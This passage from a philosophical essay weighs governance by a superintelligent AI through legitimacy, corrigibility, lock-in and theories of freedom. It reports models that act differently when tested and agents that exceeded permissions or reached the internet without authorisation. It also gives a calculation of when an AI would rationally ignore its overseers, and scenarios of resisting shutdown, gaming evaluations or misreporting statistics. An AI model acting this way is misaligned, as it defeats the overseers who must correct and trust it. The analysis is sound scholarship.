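With a 20% chance of success, a group that expects to keep 95% of what it values would fight only if its losses from fighting were below 0.01. A religious community that expects to keep 30% would accept losses of up to 0.14. Once the AI controls enough robots, the chance of success falls almost to zero and neither group has a reason to fight. Anyone who intends to resist must therefore do so before the launch, which is when violence is most likely. The political scientist James Fearon gave a similar explanation for preventive wars, in which a state may attack now because it can't rely on a rival's promises once the rival grows stronger.

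The makers could reduce the danger by raising *s*, for example by promising to limit the AI to a narrow mandate or to let communities keep their own customs. These promises help only if people believe the AI will honor them once it no longer has to.

A quiet population has not necessarily consented. Lichter and colleagues describe strikes and demonstrations across East Germany in June 1953, and about 2.7 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, left the country between 1949 and 1961. The government then built the Berlin Wall, after which only about 0.1% of the population managed to leave each year on average. The country was fairly stable through most of the 1960s and 1970s, as people tried to make the best of a system they couldn't escape. The protests of 1989 showed that this calm had not meant approval.

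## Whether people could correct or remove the AI

The East German protests of 1989 succeeded partly because the government depended on people who could refuse to defend it. When about 70,000 demonstrators marched through Leipzig on 9 October, the police and soldiers waiting nearby let them pass. A governing AI with its own robots would not need human police or soldiers, so anyone who wanted to change its rules or remove it could not rely on them refusing to defend it.

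Every government makes mistakes and needs a way to find and undo them. Suppose a city imposes a curfew and the violence moves indoors. Doctors notice the injuries, a newspaper prints the figures, an opposition party promises to end the curfew, and the voters elect it. If a governing AI had imposed the curfew, it might reply that the policy will prevent something worse in ten years, for reasons too complicated for any human to follow. People would then risk causing that harm if they overruled the AI, or continuing to suffer for nothing if they deferred to it.

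### Rost's six requirements

Theories of government usually assume that rulers and ruled think in roughly the same way. In *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, Rost (2026) calls this assumption "cognitive comparability". A patient reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion and find any mistakes. Rost argues that people could not do the same with a superintelligence, because its advantage would come from reasoning that no human can perform. The paper is a preprint, circulated before peer review was complete.

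Rost tests an arrangement in which the AI is far more capable than any person or institution, but a constitution limits it to a task such as watching for threats to human survival or checking that countries keep a treaty. Human governments keep their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI, and must renew its authority at regular intervals. He also assumes the AI at least tries to do its job. This arrangement is close to a narrow mandate, so an AI with a broader one would probably do worse on his tests.

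Rost sets six requirements and treats each as necessary. He illustrates each with a human institution whose members have more knowledge or power than the people they govern, but not overwhelmingly more.

| Requirement | Question | Human comparison | Type of failure under a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons for its decisions? | A court that used a secret sentencing algorithm | Needs new theory |
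| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself and face consequences? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively challenge its power? | The European Commission | Needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where more local institutions cannot? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Better design might help |
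| Resilience | Does society keep working if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Better design might help |

Rost calls the failures of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience structural because he expects them in any AI that fits his description. He thinks people might repair two of them with better institutions. To help with subsidiarity, independent judges could enforce the limits of the AI's mandate. To improve resilience, several AIs could replace the single one.

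He thinks legitimacy and non-domination need new political theory. Philosophers have not worked out what would justify a decision to people who cannot understand the justification. Philip Pettit's theory of non-domination requires that people control their ruler, but philosophers have not explained what that would mean when the ruler is far more capable than they are.

The argument about legitimacy is weaker if the AI can explain its conclusions. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning they could not follow even if they saw all of it. He accepts that better tools for studying AI might solve the first problem, but he expects a superintelligence to present the second, since it would lose its advantage if it had to think in ways humans understand. But finding an answer and justifying it are different tasks. A chess player who could never have found a computer's winning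 move may understand it after seeing the next few moves. An AI could perhaps explain many of its rules this way, though a forecast that rests on millions of small facts about a city may have no short explanation.

Rost also answers the objection that he biased his assessment by taking his requirements from democratic theory. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results, with central banks doing well on accountability and sentencing algorithms doing badly on legitimacy. This shows that institutions can meet the requirements, but not that a superintelligence should have to. Someone who cares only about how well people live under a ruler could reject several of them.

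### Checks that fail together

A central bank makes decisions that most voters don't understand, yet elected politicians can hold it to account. It publishes minutes, its governor answers questions in parliament, and politicians choose the governor's successor. If the minutes are vague, the questioning may still reveal a mistake. Legislators can see whether inflation is on target, and their own economists can help them judge the governor's answers.

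Rost argues that these checks would stop being independent under a superintelligence. Publishing the AI's reasoning helps only if somebody can understand it, questioning the AI helps only if somebody can evaluate its answers, and people cannot know when to punish or replace it unless they can recognise bad performance. All the checks therefore depend on people being able to understand and judge the AI, and would fail together if people could not.

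Suppose each of three checks misses 20% of serious mistakes. If the checks fail independently, 0.8% of those mistakes (0.2³) get past all three. If they always fail together, 20% do, which is 25 times as many.

People would probably still have some ways to check the AI. A doctor can count broken bones without understanding the reasons for a curfew, and people don't need great intelligence to cut off a computer's electricity if they still control the power station. Rost's claim is more convincing about subtle mistakes, such as a policy that slowly makes people lonelier, than about a sudden rise in deaths.

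In a companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Rost looks for early signs of the problem by applying the six requirements to existing arrangements, from American sentencing algorithms to the voluntary safety commitments of AI companies. He finds that legitimacy and non-domination are under strain more consistently than corrigibility and resilience. The remedies also change as AI becomes more capable. The sentencing tool COMPAS is hard to examine because its owner keeps the method secret, so a law forcing the owner to publish it would largely solve the problem. Some recent AI models can detect when somebody is testing them and change their behaviour, and publishing their inner workings would not solve that.

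The evidence is only suggestive. Rost gave all 36 ratings himself, and one of his six cases, nuclear inspection, is an analogy without AI. The most capable systems in the sample also have some of the weakest rules, so he cannot tell whether the strain on legitimacy comes from the AI's ability or from poor institutions. COMPAS is a reason to suspect the institutions, because it strains legitimacy even though it predicts reoffending hardly better than untrained volunteers.

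### Why knowing best does not make someone the boss

Even if a superintelligence always knew the best rule, it might have no right to impose it. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

Estlund argues that a government's authority depends on whether its justification is acceptable to every reasonable point of view. He does not require consent, because most people have never consented to their government. Suppose one religion is true and its priests know God's will. An atheist who honestly doubts this has a reasonable objection to living under the priests' laws, even though the atheist is mistaken. A racist's objection to equal treatment does not count, because Estlund excludes views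 that are vicious or crazy.

Rule by AI would have to meet the same standard. People could reasonably doubt that a machine understands right and wrong, or that its makers gave it good goals. Even if the machine were right, that would not answer their doubts. Here too, people are much more likely to accept a narrow mandate than a broad one.

Estlund's objection allows for some powerful experts. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he writes that there can be legitimate bosses and agrees that a ruling majority also bosses people. He defends democracy by comparing it to a jury. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, because a fair trial tends to find the truth and is a way of deciding that people can accept. A democratic vote to appoint an AI for a limited task might also give it some authority, provided voters could later reconsider.

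*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes how the philosopher Jason Brennan, who favours rule by well-informed people, avoids claiming that experts deserve to rule because they are experts. He argues instead that bad voters are incompetent and so have no right to exercise power over others. Compared with a superintelligence, however, everybody might look incompetent. Brennan's argument would support removing people from government altogether only if competence meant being as good as the best available ruler, a standard no human government could meet in a world with superintelligence.

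People would also disagree about which AI to trust. *Authority and Expertise* argues that citizens in a divided society normally either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones. No single expert then has general authority over everyone. If a religious community trusted an AI trained on its scriptures and its neighbours trusted another, neither AI would be an expert whom everyone had reason to obey.

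### Judging a ruler by its record

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a better defence of rule by AI. He thinks an authority serves people by helping them act on reasons they already have. A hiker who wants to get home before dark has reason to follow a mountain guide, because she is more likely to succeed that way than by trusting her own sense of direction. She does not need to understand how the guide chose the path.

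*The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out Raz's conditions for legitimate authority. People must do better by following the authority than by deciding for themselves, and the authority must base its commands on reasons that already apply to them. Getting the right answer must also matter more than making one's own choice. Stopping someone from releasing a virus easily meets this last condition, but choosing a woman's husband for her usually does not, even if an AI would choose better, because part of the marriage's value comes from her having chosen it.

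It is less clear whether people also have to know that the authority meets these conditions. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), wrote that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects". Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work suggest the opposite, because Raz treats people's reasons as facts that hold whatever anyone believes. If legitimacy has to be knowable, an AI could govern perfectly and still have no right to rule, because nobody could tell that it met the conditions.

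If an authority's legitimacy does not have to be knowable, Raz's theory may count too many authorities as legitimate. *The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses Scott Hershovitz's objection that the theory cannot deny legitimacy to a rational, expert dictator. A superintelligence would be an extreme example, since it could meet the first condition on many subjects without asking anyone's opinion.

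An AI with a narrow mandate would be hard to judge by its record. Suppose that without the AI, civilization would have a 1% chance of collapsing each year. The chance of surviving fifty years would still be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, so fifty years without a collapse would be weak evidence that the AI had done anything useful. The AI could list the plots it had stopped, but people would have to trust its account of what the plotters would have done.

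Assaults are common enough for people to compare their number before and after the AI takes over. But the AI could affect how assaults are recorded as well as how many occur. It might classify some as accidents. It might also reduce violence by discouraging people from leaving home, and not report the loneliness this causes. Rost adds that people need to know whether their measurements capture what they care about, and the AI may be the only one able to tell. The superior understanding that supports its claim to rule would then also make that claim harder to check.

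Independent researchers could gather their own evidence, for example by leaving randomly chosen towns under human police, interviewing the residents and comparing them with people elsewhere. The AI would probably work out which of the towns it governed were being used for comparison and might govern those unusually well, much as some current models behave differently during tests. Researchers could reduce this risk by choosing new towns without warning, as long as the AI did not control their data and communications. Raz's defence therefore works best for results that people can observe for themselves.

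### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction, restriction or shutdown. It is hard to achieve because people who might switch an AI off are an obstacle to almost any goal it has, as with the AI Nanny.

In 2015, Nate Soares and three co-authors examined some simple ways to keep an AI from resisting shutdown. If programmers reward an AI for being shut down, it may try to provoke a shutdown. They could balance the rewards so that it gets the same reward whether it shuts down or keeps running, but then it has no incentive to repair a broken off switch or tell anyone about it.

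Another approach makes the AI unsure what people want. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors showed that such uncertainty can give it a reason to leave the switch alone, because an attempt to shut it down is evidence that it has made a mistake. A simplified version shows why this may not work for a superintelligence. Suppose a good plan is worth 1, a bad plan is worth −1 and a cancelled plan is worth 0. The AI believes that its plan is good with probability *q*, and its human overseers judge any plan correctly with probability *r*. The expected values are

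acting without permission: 2*q* − 1

asking and obeying the answer: *q* + *r* − 1

Asking the overseers is better only when *r* > *q*, that is, when the AI trusts their judgement more than its own. If they are right 90% of the time, the AI should ask when it is 60% sure of its plan and ignore them when it is 99% sure. A corrigible AI would have to obey even in the second case, and sometimes people would die because it gave up a plan that was right.

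Rost sees three main ways to get a superintelligence to accept correction, and each has a problem. It could value human control for its own sake, but nobody knows how to give it that value reliably. It could run on machinery that it cannot tamper with, but nobody has shown how to build this for a superintelligence. Or it could be too weak to resist, but then it would not be the powerful ruler that the proposals describe. Rost also allows that an AI might choose to accept human control because it governs better when people trust it. People could hardly rely on that, since the AI might later change its mind.

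In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that some of their models had gone beyond the tasks and systems they had permission to work on. An AI may break a restriction simply to finish its task, without any wish for power. The companies could respond by stopping work on the models because they controlled the computers, but a governing AI might control the computers it runs on.

### Term limits, renewals and rival AIs

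Roman dictators are the best-known example of powerful rulers who gave up power on time. In an emergency, Rome could give one man almost complete authority for up to six months. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Rost points out that Cincinnatus lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't. Four centuries later, Julius Caesar had a loyal army and became dictator for life.

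A time limit on an AI needs similar support. The AI Nanny's 200-year limit would give nobody alive at its launch a chance to remove it. A five-year limit would be better, especially if the AI's authority ended automatically unless people renewed it. But after five years, people might depend on the AI for policing and medicine, and switching it off could be dangerous. They could prepare by continuing to train human police and doctors and by running some regions without the AI for a month each year. These exercises would have drawbacks, but people would also learn whether the off switch worked.

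Renewal by vote works only if voters can judge the AI without its influence. An AI that argues better than champion debaters could probably win any campaign it joined, so it would have to stay out of the debate about its own future. It also should not replace the vote with a prediction of the result. Revel and Pénigaud recall another Asimov story, "Franchise" (1955), in which a computer briefly interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who should run the country. A governing AI could learn public opinion just as efficiently, but an election also lets people remove a ruler who disagrees with them.

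Restricting the AI to one subject would protect everything else, if the restriction held. Rost warns that legislatures might give the AI more work because it had done so well, a crisis might push it beyond its limits, or it might exploit an unclear boundary. For example, an AI that prevents plagues could reasonably treat farms, travel and crowded housing as part of its job. Rost suggests a constitution that is hard to change, emergency plans written in advance, and independent judges to decide where the boundary lies.

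These safeguards need to be binding. In the European Union, national parliaments can object that a proposed law covers something countries should decide for themselves. Twelve parliaments objected to a proposal about workers' collective action in 2012, and the European Commission withdrew it. But the Commission denied that the objection was correct and said it was withdrawing the proposal because it lacked political support. The rules required the Commission only to review the proposal, so it could have gone ahead. A governing AI with the same freedom could review every objection without changing any of its decisions.

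Rost also suggests limiting a superintelligence to subjects where people can judge the results. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the usual case for a narrow mandate, which is preventing a civilization-ending attack. That is the strongest reason for an AI to act, but people would have very little evidence of whether the AI is needed.

Several AIs could monitor one another, which would reduce the risk that one faulty AI brings down the whole system. One AI might also explain another's mistake in terms people could understand. The AIs should come from different makers, learn from different data and run on separate hardware, since identical copies would probably make the same errors. Even then, they might cooperate against people. In 2026, many OpenAI agents reached the internet without permission, which shows that having many AIs is not enough to protect people. If two superintelligences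 disagreed, people would also need some way to choose between arguments they could not fully assess.

Shutdown drills, short terms and rival AIs are most useful when they are used together and early on, while people still run the power stations and the courts. None of them gives people much control over an AI that resists and no longer depends on people for anything.

### States that no longer need their citizens

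People could also lose control without any AI disobeying them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments listen to their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the army and police. Even a dictator needs officials to follow orders, and has to worry that they might stop.

AI could remove these needs one at a time. If machines did most of the work, governments would collect most of their taxes from AI companies and have less reason to educate people or keep them healthy. Automated police would not refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing laws meant. Crime and corruption might fall at the same time, so voters might see little reason to object as they lost influence.

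Competition would make it hard to stop replacing people with AI. A country that kept human officials and soldiers could fall behind one that replaced them, and a company that insisted on human managers could lose customers. Companies that profited from automation could also use the money to influence politics and public opinion. Each decision might look reasonable even if together they led to a result nobody wanted.

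As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil. Their governments depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. The comparison is useful but not decisive. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions. Its government also still needed Norwegian workers, officials and soldiers, whom a fully automated state would not need.

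*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold, because people who lost their jobs might vote to restrict AI while their votes still counted, or the disruption might damage the economy that pays for AI research. But in these scenarios strikes, taxes and protests lose their force as automation spreads, so resistance would have to come early.

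Gradual disempowerment would weaken most safeguards against a governing AI. A parliament might have the legal right to remove the AI but depend on it for money, information and police. The AI could then stay in power without breaking the law, because members of parliament would know that the country could not function without it.

### Lock-in

Lock-in is a situation that nobody can undo. Past rulers have tried to make their regimes permanent, but they grew old, their successors had different goals, their subjects rebelled or their neighbours invaded. In a 2022 paper on artificial general intelligence and lock-in, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove most of these obstacles. They conclude that an institution built on it could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

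An AI does not have to age, and it can store exact copies of its goals. If one copy becomes corrupted, the AI can compare several and restore the version that most share. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of the same error between checks, the chance that at least two have it is about 0.03%, and more copies reduce that chance further. The AI could also keep digital versions of its founders' minds and consult them whenever the meaning of a goal was in doubt. If the institution were also a singleton, it would face little risk of rebellion or invasion.

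The argument shows only that very long lock-in may be possible. It depends on people learning to give AI stable goals and on one institution becoming powerful enough to stop everyone else. Even if a goal is copied exactly, an AI may interpret it differently in a world its makers never imagined.

The harm from lock-in would depend on which rules became permanent. A permanent ban on releasing plagues would do people very little harm, provided the AI could not stretch it to cover other things. Permanent rules about family life would be much worse. If an AI had locked in English law in 1885, sex between men would still be a crime in England. The makers could instead have the AI permanently protect people's right to revise the rules. But people could use that right against the AI only if the AI let them.

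## Freedom under a benevolent ruler

Suppose the AI governs well, means well, hardly ever interferes with anyone, and would always let people revise the rules. It is still not obvious whether its subjects are free, because philosophers mean at least three different things by freedom.

One case can test all three. An AI in a city of a million people could stop anything they do, but it stops somebody only about once a year. Ruth lives there for eighty years. If everyone is equally likely to be stopped, the chance that the AI ever stops her is about 1 in 12,500.

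### Freedom as absence of interference

In his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", the philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative from positive liberty. Negative liberty is the absence of interference by other people, and by this standard Ruth seems almost completely free. Berlin accepted that a liberal-minded despot could allow his subjects a great deal of negative liberty, because it depends on how much a ruler interferes, not on who rules.

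But people can lose much of their freedom even if the AI rarely interferes. It may step in only once a year because everybody knows it would stop them and has given up trying. Berlin saw that if freedom meant only getting what one wants, a prisoner could become free by ceasing to want to leave. He therefore compared freedom to the number of doors open to a person, including doors the person has no wish to use. To measure Ruth's negative liberty, we need to know what the AI would stop her from doing if she tried. If it would stop her from leaving her husband as well as from committing murder, she is much less free than if it would stop her only from committing murder, even if she never tries to leave.

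The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer add that combinations of actions matter too. Suppose Ruth may criticise the AI and may travel abroad, but the AI would cancel her trip if she criticised it. She loses some negative liberty because she can do either but not both. If the AI would let her do both, she loses no negative liberty. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) mentions Kramer's example of a gentle giant who could overpower everyone nearby but prefers to live alone. Kramer thinks the giant does not make his neighbours any less free.

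### Freedom as self-direction

Berlin's positive liberty means being one's own master, or living by one's own decisions. John Stuart Mill had defended something similar in *On Liberty* (1859), which he called individuality. Mill accepted that a person could be guided along a good path and kept from harm without ever choosing for himself, but he asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. He thought that a sensible person's own plan of life is best because it is that person's own, even if somebody else could design a plan that was better in itself.

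Ruth's self-direction depends largely on how she responds to the AI. If she chooses a career, regrets it and starts again without asking for permission, an AI that never interferes has not reduced her self-direction. But she loses much of it if she consults the AI before every decision or arranges her life to please it, even though nobody has stopped her from doing anything.

Mill also wanted people to try "experiments in living", so that others could see how unusual ways of life turn out. The AI in Ruth's city permits such experiments, but it could still discourage them. If it announced that a planned commune would break up within two years, the founders might never start. Even if the forecast was right, they would lose what they might have learned by trying.

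The ideal of self-direction can also serve as an excuse for interference. Berlin warned that rulers may claim to know what people's "real" selves want, force them to do it, and call the result freedom. Coherent extrapolated volition runs this risk. When the AI hands Fred the box with the diamond in it, he agrees with the choice as soon as he looks inside. But the AI is directing his life if it stops him from marrying because it predicts that a wiser Fred would not want to, and he cannot recognise himself in that prediction.

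### Freedom as non-domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a third account of freedom, which he calls republican. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, he traces it from the Roman republic to the revolutions of seventeenth-century England and eighteenth-century America and France. It concerns people's power over each other rather than free will, so it would not matter here if the AI could predict everything Ruth does.

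The usual example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. Nobody interferes with the slave, so he has plenty of negative liberty, but it seems wrong to call him free. *Digital Domination* (2025) points out that such a slave will probably adapt his behaviour to what the master wants, because he expects the master to step in otherwise. The master can therefore control him without interfering. Pettit compares this to a rider who lets the reins hang loose. He also gives Berlin's doors a doorkeeper who could shut any of them. Ruth has such a doorkeeper, though she may have as many open doors as anyone in history.

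In 1997, Pettit set out three conditions for domination. One party dominates another to the extent that

1. it is able to interfere with the other
2. its interference would be arbitrary, meaning that it can interfere or not as it pleases
3. the interference would affect choices that the other could otherwise make.

He later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", meaning that the person subjected to the interference does not control it. Simpson illustrates the difference with a man who wants to drink less, so he gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and tells her to return it only after 24 hours' notice. When she makes him wait, she interferes with him but does not dominate him, because she is following his instructions. If she kept the key on her own initiative, out of concern for his health, she would dominate him. An AI could likewise interfere with people on their instructions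 or on its own initiative.

By this standard Ruth is unfree, even though her chance of being stopped is only 1 in 12,500. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, explain that the relevant probability is how likely interference would be if somebody powerful wanted to interfere. For a free person, that probability is low. Ruth's risk is low only because the AI does not want to stop her. If it did, her risk would be close to 100%.

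Under Pettit's informal "eyeball test", people are free enough when they can look each other in the eye without having reason to fear or defer to each other because of the other's power to interfere. Ruth can do this with her neighbours but not with the AI, because its power to interfere gives her good reason to defer to it.

### Sparrow's argument

In 2023, the philosopher Robert Sparrow used Pettit's theory to argue that even a friendly superintelligence would be a disaster for human freedom. He began with a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that if people were lucky, the machines might keep them as pets. Some people like the idea. According to Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said in 2015 that people would want to be "the family pet". Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

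1. A superintelligence would be able to interfere in people's choices, which meets Pettit's first and third conditions.
2. Its power would be arbitrary even if it always acted in people's interests. A benevolent dictator decides for himself what those interests are and whether to serve them. Power stops being arbitrary only when something forces its holder to respect people's interests as they themselves understand them.
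3. In a republic, contestation does this. Citizens can challenge any decision, and the government has to justify it in terms they accept.
4. A challenge has no force unless citizens can act when the justification fails to convince them. Their ultimate check is the ability to overthrow the government. Sparrow's phrase is that power must be "hostage to reason".
5. People could not overthrow a superintelligence. Writers on friendly AI assume this themselves, which is why they worry so much about making it friendly.
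6. A friendly superintelligence would therefore dominate people.

A well-loved dog is in the same position. Its owner may let it roam the house but can shut the door tomorrow, and the dog can't stop them. Sparrow expects that people would try to please the AI, as pets please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while wondering whether their luck would last. He concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason not to build a superintelligence at all.

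The fifth step is doubtful for an early AI, while people still control its electricity, but it becomes more convincing as the AI takes over power stations and policing. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) adds that republicans normally address domination by reforming institutions, which does not work when the gap in ability itself causes the domination.

Sparrow also leaves out the domination that an AI could end. Pettit distinguishes domination by private individuals from domination by the state. A woman whose husband beats her already has a master, and an AI that enforced the criminal law would take away his power over her. She would exchange a cruel master at home for a kind one that rarely acts. Pettit holds that domination comes in degrees, so a republican could say that she had become freer without being fully free. This is a serious consideration in the AI's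 favour, and it comes from the theory Sparrow uses against it.

### An AI that cannot want to interfere

Someone might build an AI that is unable to want to control people. Sparrow replies that a guarantee of good behaviour is not enough if the machine could still interfere whenever it wanted to, so the design would have to make that desire impossible. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether the machine would still be an agent if they did. If its motives could never change, any mistake it made about people's interests would also be permanent.

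Luck finds the doubt about agency unconvincing. Most people cannot form a desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less capable of acting for themselves. Pettit's theory also leaves some room for this reply. Simpson notes that Pettit usually requires an external check on powerful people but makes an exception for an internal check that disables them, as a phobia does. An AI would not dominate Ruth if it were as unable to interfere with her as a man with a paralysing fear of heights is to follow her up a ladder.

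But an AI that could not interfere with anyone could not govern anyone either. It would have to be unable to interfere only in certain matters, so that it could prevent a plague but could not stop people from marrying. It would still have to decide what counts as starting a plague, and a wedding with 300 guests might count because it could spread disease. Its makers would also have to be unable to remove this limit, or they would dominate people through the AI.

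Restricting the AI's tools would protect people better than restricting its motives. An AI that controls only DNA synthesisers cannot stop a wedding, whatever its motives. A narrow mandate does not by itself preserve republican freedom, because an AI dominates people if it is able to interfere with them, even if its mandate forbids it. People living under an AI with a narrow mandate and a million robots would still depend on its goodwill in every part of their lives.

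### An AI that only carries out human decisions

Alternatively, people could make the decisions. The AI would ask them what they want, listen to their debates and find the most efficient way to do what they decide. Sparrow accepts that people can use AI as a tool like this, but thinks that a superintelligence would obey only for as long as it chose to. If people could not remove it when it stopped obeying, they would be relying on its goodwill.

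Simpson observes that Pettit's theory could be satisfied without elections. Suppose some process could accurately discover everyone's political preferences, perhaps from their internet searches and posts, and give each person equal influence over policy. If people also stood ready to resist a government that ignored the results, Pettit's conditions would be met. A governing AI could probably do better than any human government at discovering preferences and weighing them equally, but preserving people's ability to resist would be much harder.

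According to Lovett and Pettit, that ability requires people to know that others would join them, to know that the others know this too, and to share some plan for acting together. In Leipzig in 1989, protesters knew they could find each other on Monday evenings after the prayers at St Nicholas Church. An AI that carried everyone's messages could prevent such gatherings without force by not delivering some of the invitations.

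Even a perfectly obedient AI could leave Ruth unfree. If a majority ordered it to close her church, it would do so at once, whereas human officials might delay, refuse or warn the congregation. Obedience to the public would stop the AI from imposing its own will on her, but it could give the majority more power over her. She would need rights that the majority could not order the AI to violate, and a way to enforce them.

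### An AI like a law of nature

Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that fades into the background like the laws of nature. Gravity always keeps Ruth from flying, but it does not dominate her, because it has no will. Lovett and Pettit define domination as an uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily, which only an agent can have. If the AI were regular enough, it might be more like gravity than a master. Simpson comes close to this idea when he says that machines might become "sources of unintentional protection", which he thinks people cannot be.

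The comparison with nature is plausible for simple devices. A synthesiser that cannot make a plague virus works the same way for everyone, and nobody needs to flatter it. The comparison becomes less plausible as the AI has to use more judgement. To tell an assault from a boxing match, the AI must consider what the people involved agreed to, and it could decide either way. People would then depend on its judgement, as Sparrow says. The comparison therefore suits a narrow mandate that needs only simple devices, but hardly suits a broad one.

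Unlike the law of gravity, the AI's rules would also have human authors. A concrete bollard has no will, but the council that installed it does, and drivers can ask the council to remove it. If nobody could change the AI's rules after its launch, people would be free from its whims and from the later whims of its makers, but stuck with any mistakes the makers had made. Pettit did not design his theory for such a ruler, and it is hard to say whether people would be dominated by the makers, who might have died centuries ago, or merely living with the results of a bad decision.

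### Whether anyone is free from domination

Simpson argues that republican freedom is impossible even among humans. People need a state to protect them from each other, and they need to be able to resist the state so that it does not dominate them. But if the people are strong enough to overthrow a government, they are also strong enough to crush any individual.

Simpson illustrates this with three masters and a slave. No master could overpower the slave alone, but any two could together. Even if all three are kind, the slave is safe only until two of them change their minds. Simpson then describes a Dalit, a member of a caste once called untouchable, who draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. His neighbours have sincerely given up their prejudice, but only their convictions prevent them from attacking him. Pettit does not count a powerful person's good convictions as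 protection, so his theory seems to imply that the man is unfree. Everyone who lives among other people is in a similar position. If Simpson is right, Sparrow holds the AI to a standard that no human society meets.

Lovett and Pettit reply that a crowd has no power over anyone until its members can act together. Their example is a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours would be strong enough to overpower her. But even if two of them wanted to, neither would know about the other, they would have no plan, and asking around for an accomplice would be risky. They do not dominate her, because as things stand they cannot attack her together. Lovett and Pettit contrast her with a Black customer in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. All the white customers know that if one of them orders him out, the others will help, so they dominate him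 even if nobody says anything.

This is a good reply about joggers, but it doesn't apply to the AI. The AI needs no accomplice, and its copies could share a plan instantly, so it is much more like the customers in the café than the strangers in the park.

The dispute continues. Simpson answered in *Freedom and Trust* (2019). Moen, in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, concludes that republican freedom might be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague to be sure. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, criticise a related theory, arguing that if the mere possibility of a constraint makes people unfree, they are unfree everywhere.

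Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's good character. If so, it might also be compatible with relying on an AI's good character, which would strengthen the case for a benevolent ruler. But relying on an AI would be riskier than relying on neighbours, because nobody could stop the AI if its character changed. A neighbour who turns violent usually needs help to do much damage, and other neighbours can stop him.

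Simpson also suspects that the real wrong in the kind master case is inequality of status rather than loss of freedom. It is unclear how much such inequality should trouble people who live under a machine. Few people feel humiliated because a computer plays better chess than they do, but a chess computer, unlike a ruling AI, cannot give them orders.

### Whether domination is always bad

Luck accepts most of what Sparrow says about domination but asks whether domination would be so terrible. He points out that God, as many philosophers conceive of him, is perfectly good, knows everything and could interfere in any choice. People could neither overthrow him nor look him in the eye as equals. By Sparrow's reasoning, people should hope that God does not exist. Anyone who hopes that God exists must reject one of Sparrow's premises.

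Some people would accept the conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, an atheist, wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God, and attributed this partly to a dislike of cosmic authority. Unlike God, who is good by definition in this discussion, an AI would be good only if engineers had succeeded in making it so.

Luck also argues from an imagined future in which a friendly AI helps humanity become rich and decadent, and people decide to protect their luxury by attacking every alien civilization that might become a rival. An AI that could never act against human interests would let them do it. Luck thinks an AI that could step in would be better, even though it would dominate humanity. He concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", with as much freedom as possible under a ruler that interferes only when interference is right. As a more familiar example of acceptable domination,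 he cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need.

The story is convincing about aliens, because the victims' interests count too. It gives less support to an AI that protects people from their own choices. The comparison with parents is limited in a similar way, as Luck recognises, because adults are not vulnerable in the way children are. Children also grow up and leave home, while people under a superintelligence might never catch up with it.

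Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler. In *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"* (2024), Koutsakis and Giannakaki reply that trusting an AI to optimise human freedom is highly problematic if people understand how it works, and even more so if they do not. The worry is reasonable because optimal freedom depends on the judgement of whoever does the optimising. If the AI were wrong about when to interfere, the people it stopped would have no remedy.

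### The moral zoo

Price and Vold raise the same worry without relying on Pettit's theory. They consider autonomy an important part of being human, and their "destination problem" is that people might give it up to "sanctimonious silicon" without noticing the limits that the moral zoo places on them.

Hidden restrictions are worse for freedom than visible ones on two of the three accounts. Hiding a restriction makes no difference to negative liberty, because the restriction removes the same options either way. But it does more damage to self-direction, because people will think they have chosen a life that the AI has arranged. Ruth might believe she had lost interest in an old boyfriend when in fact the AI had kept his letters from her. Hiding a restriction also makes domination worse, because people cannot challenge a restriction they do not know about. To respect freedom, a governing AI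 would have to tell people what it restricts.

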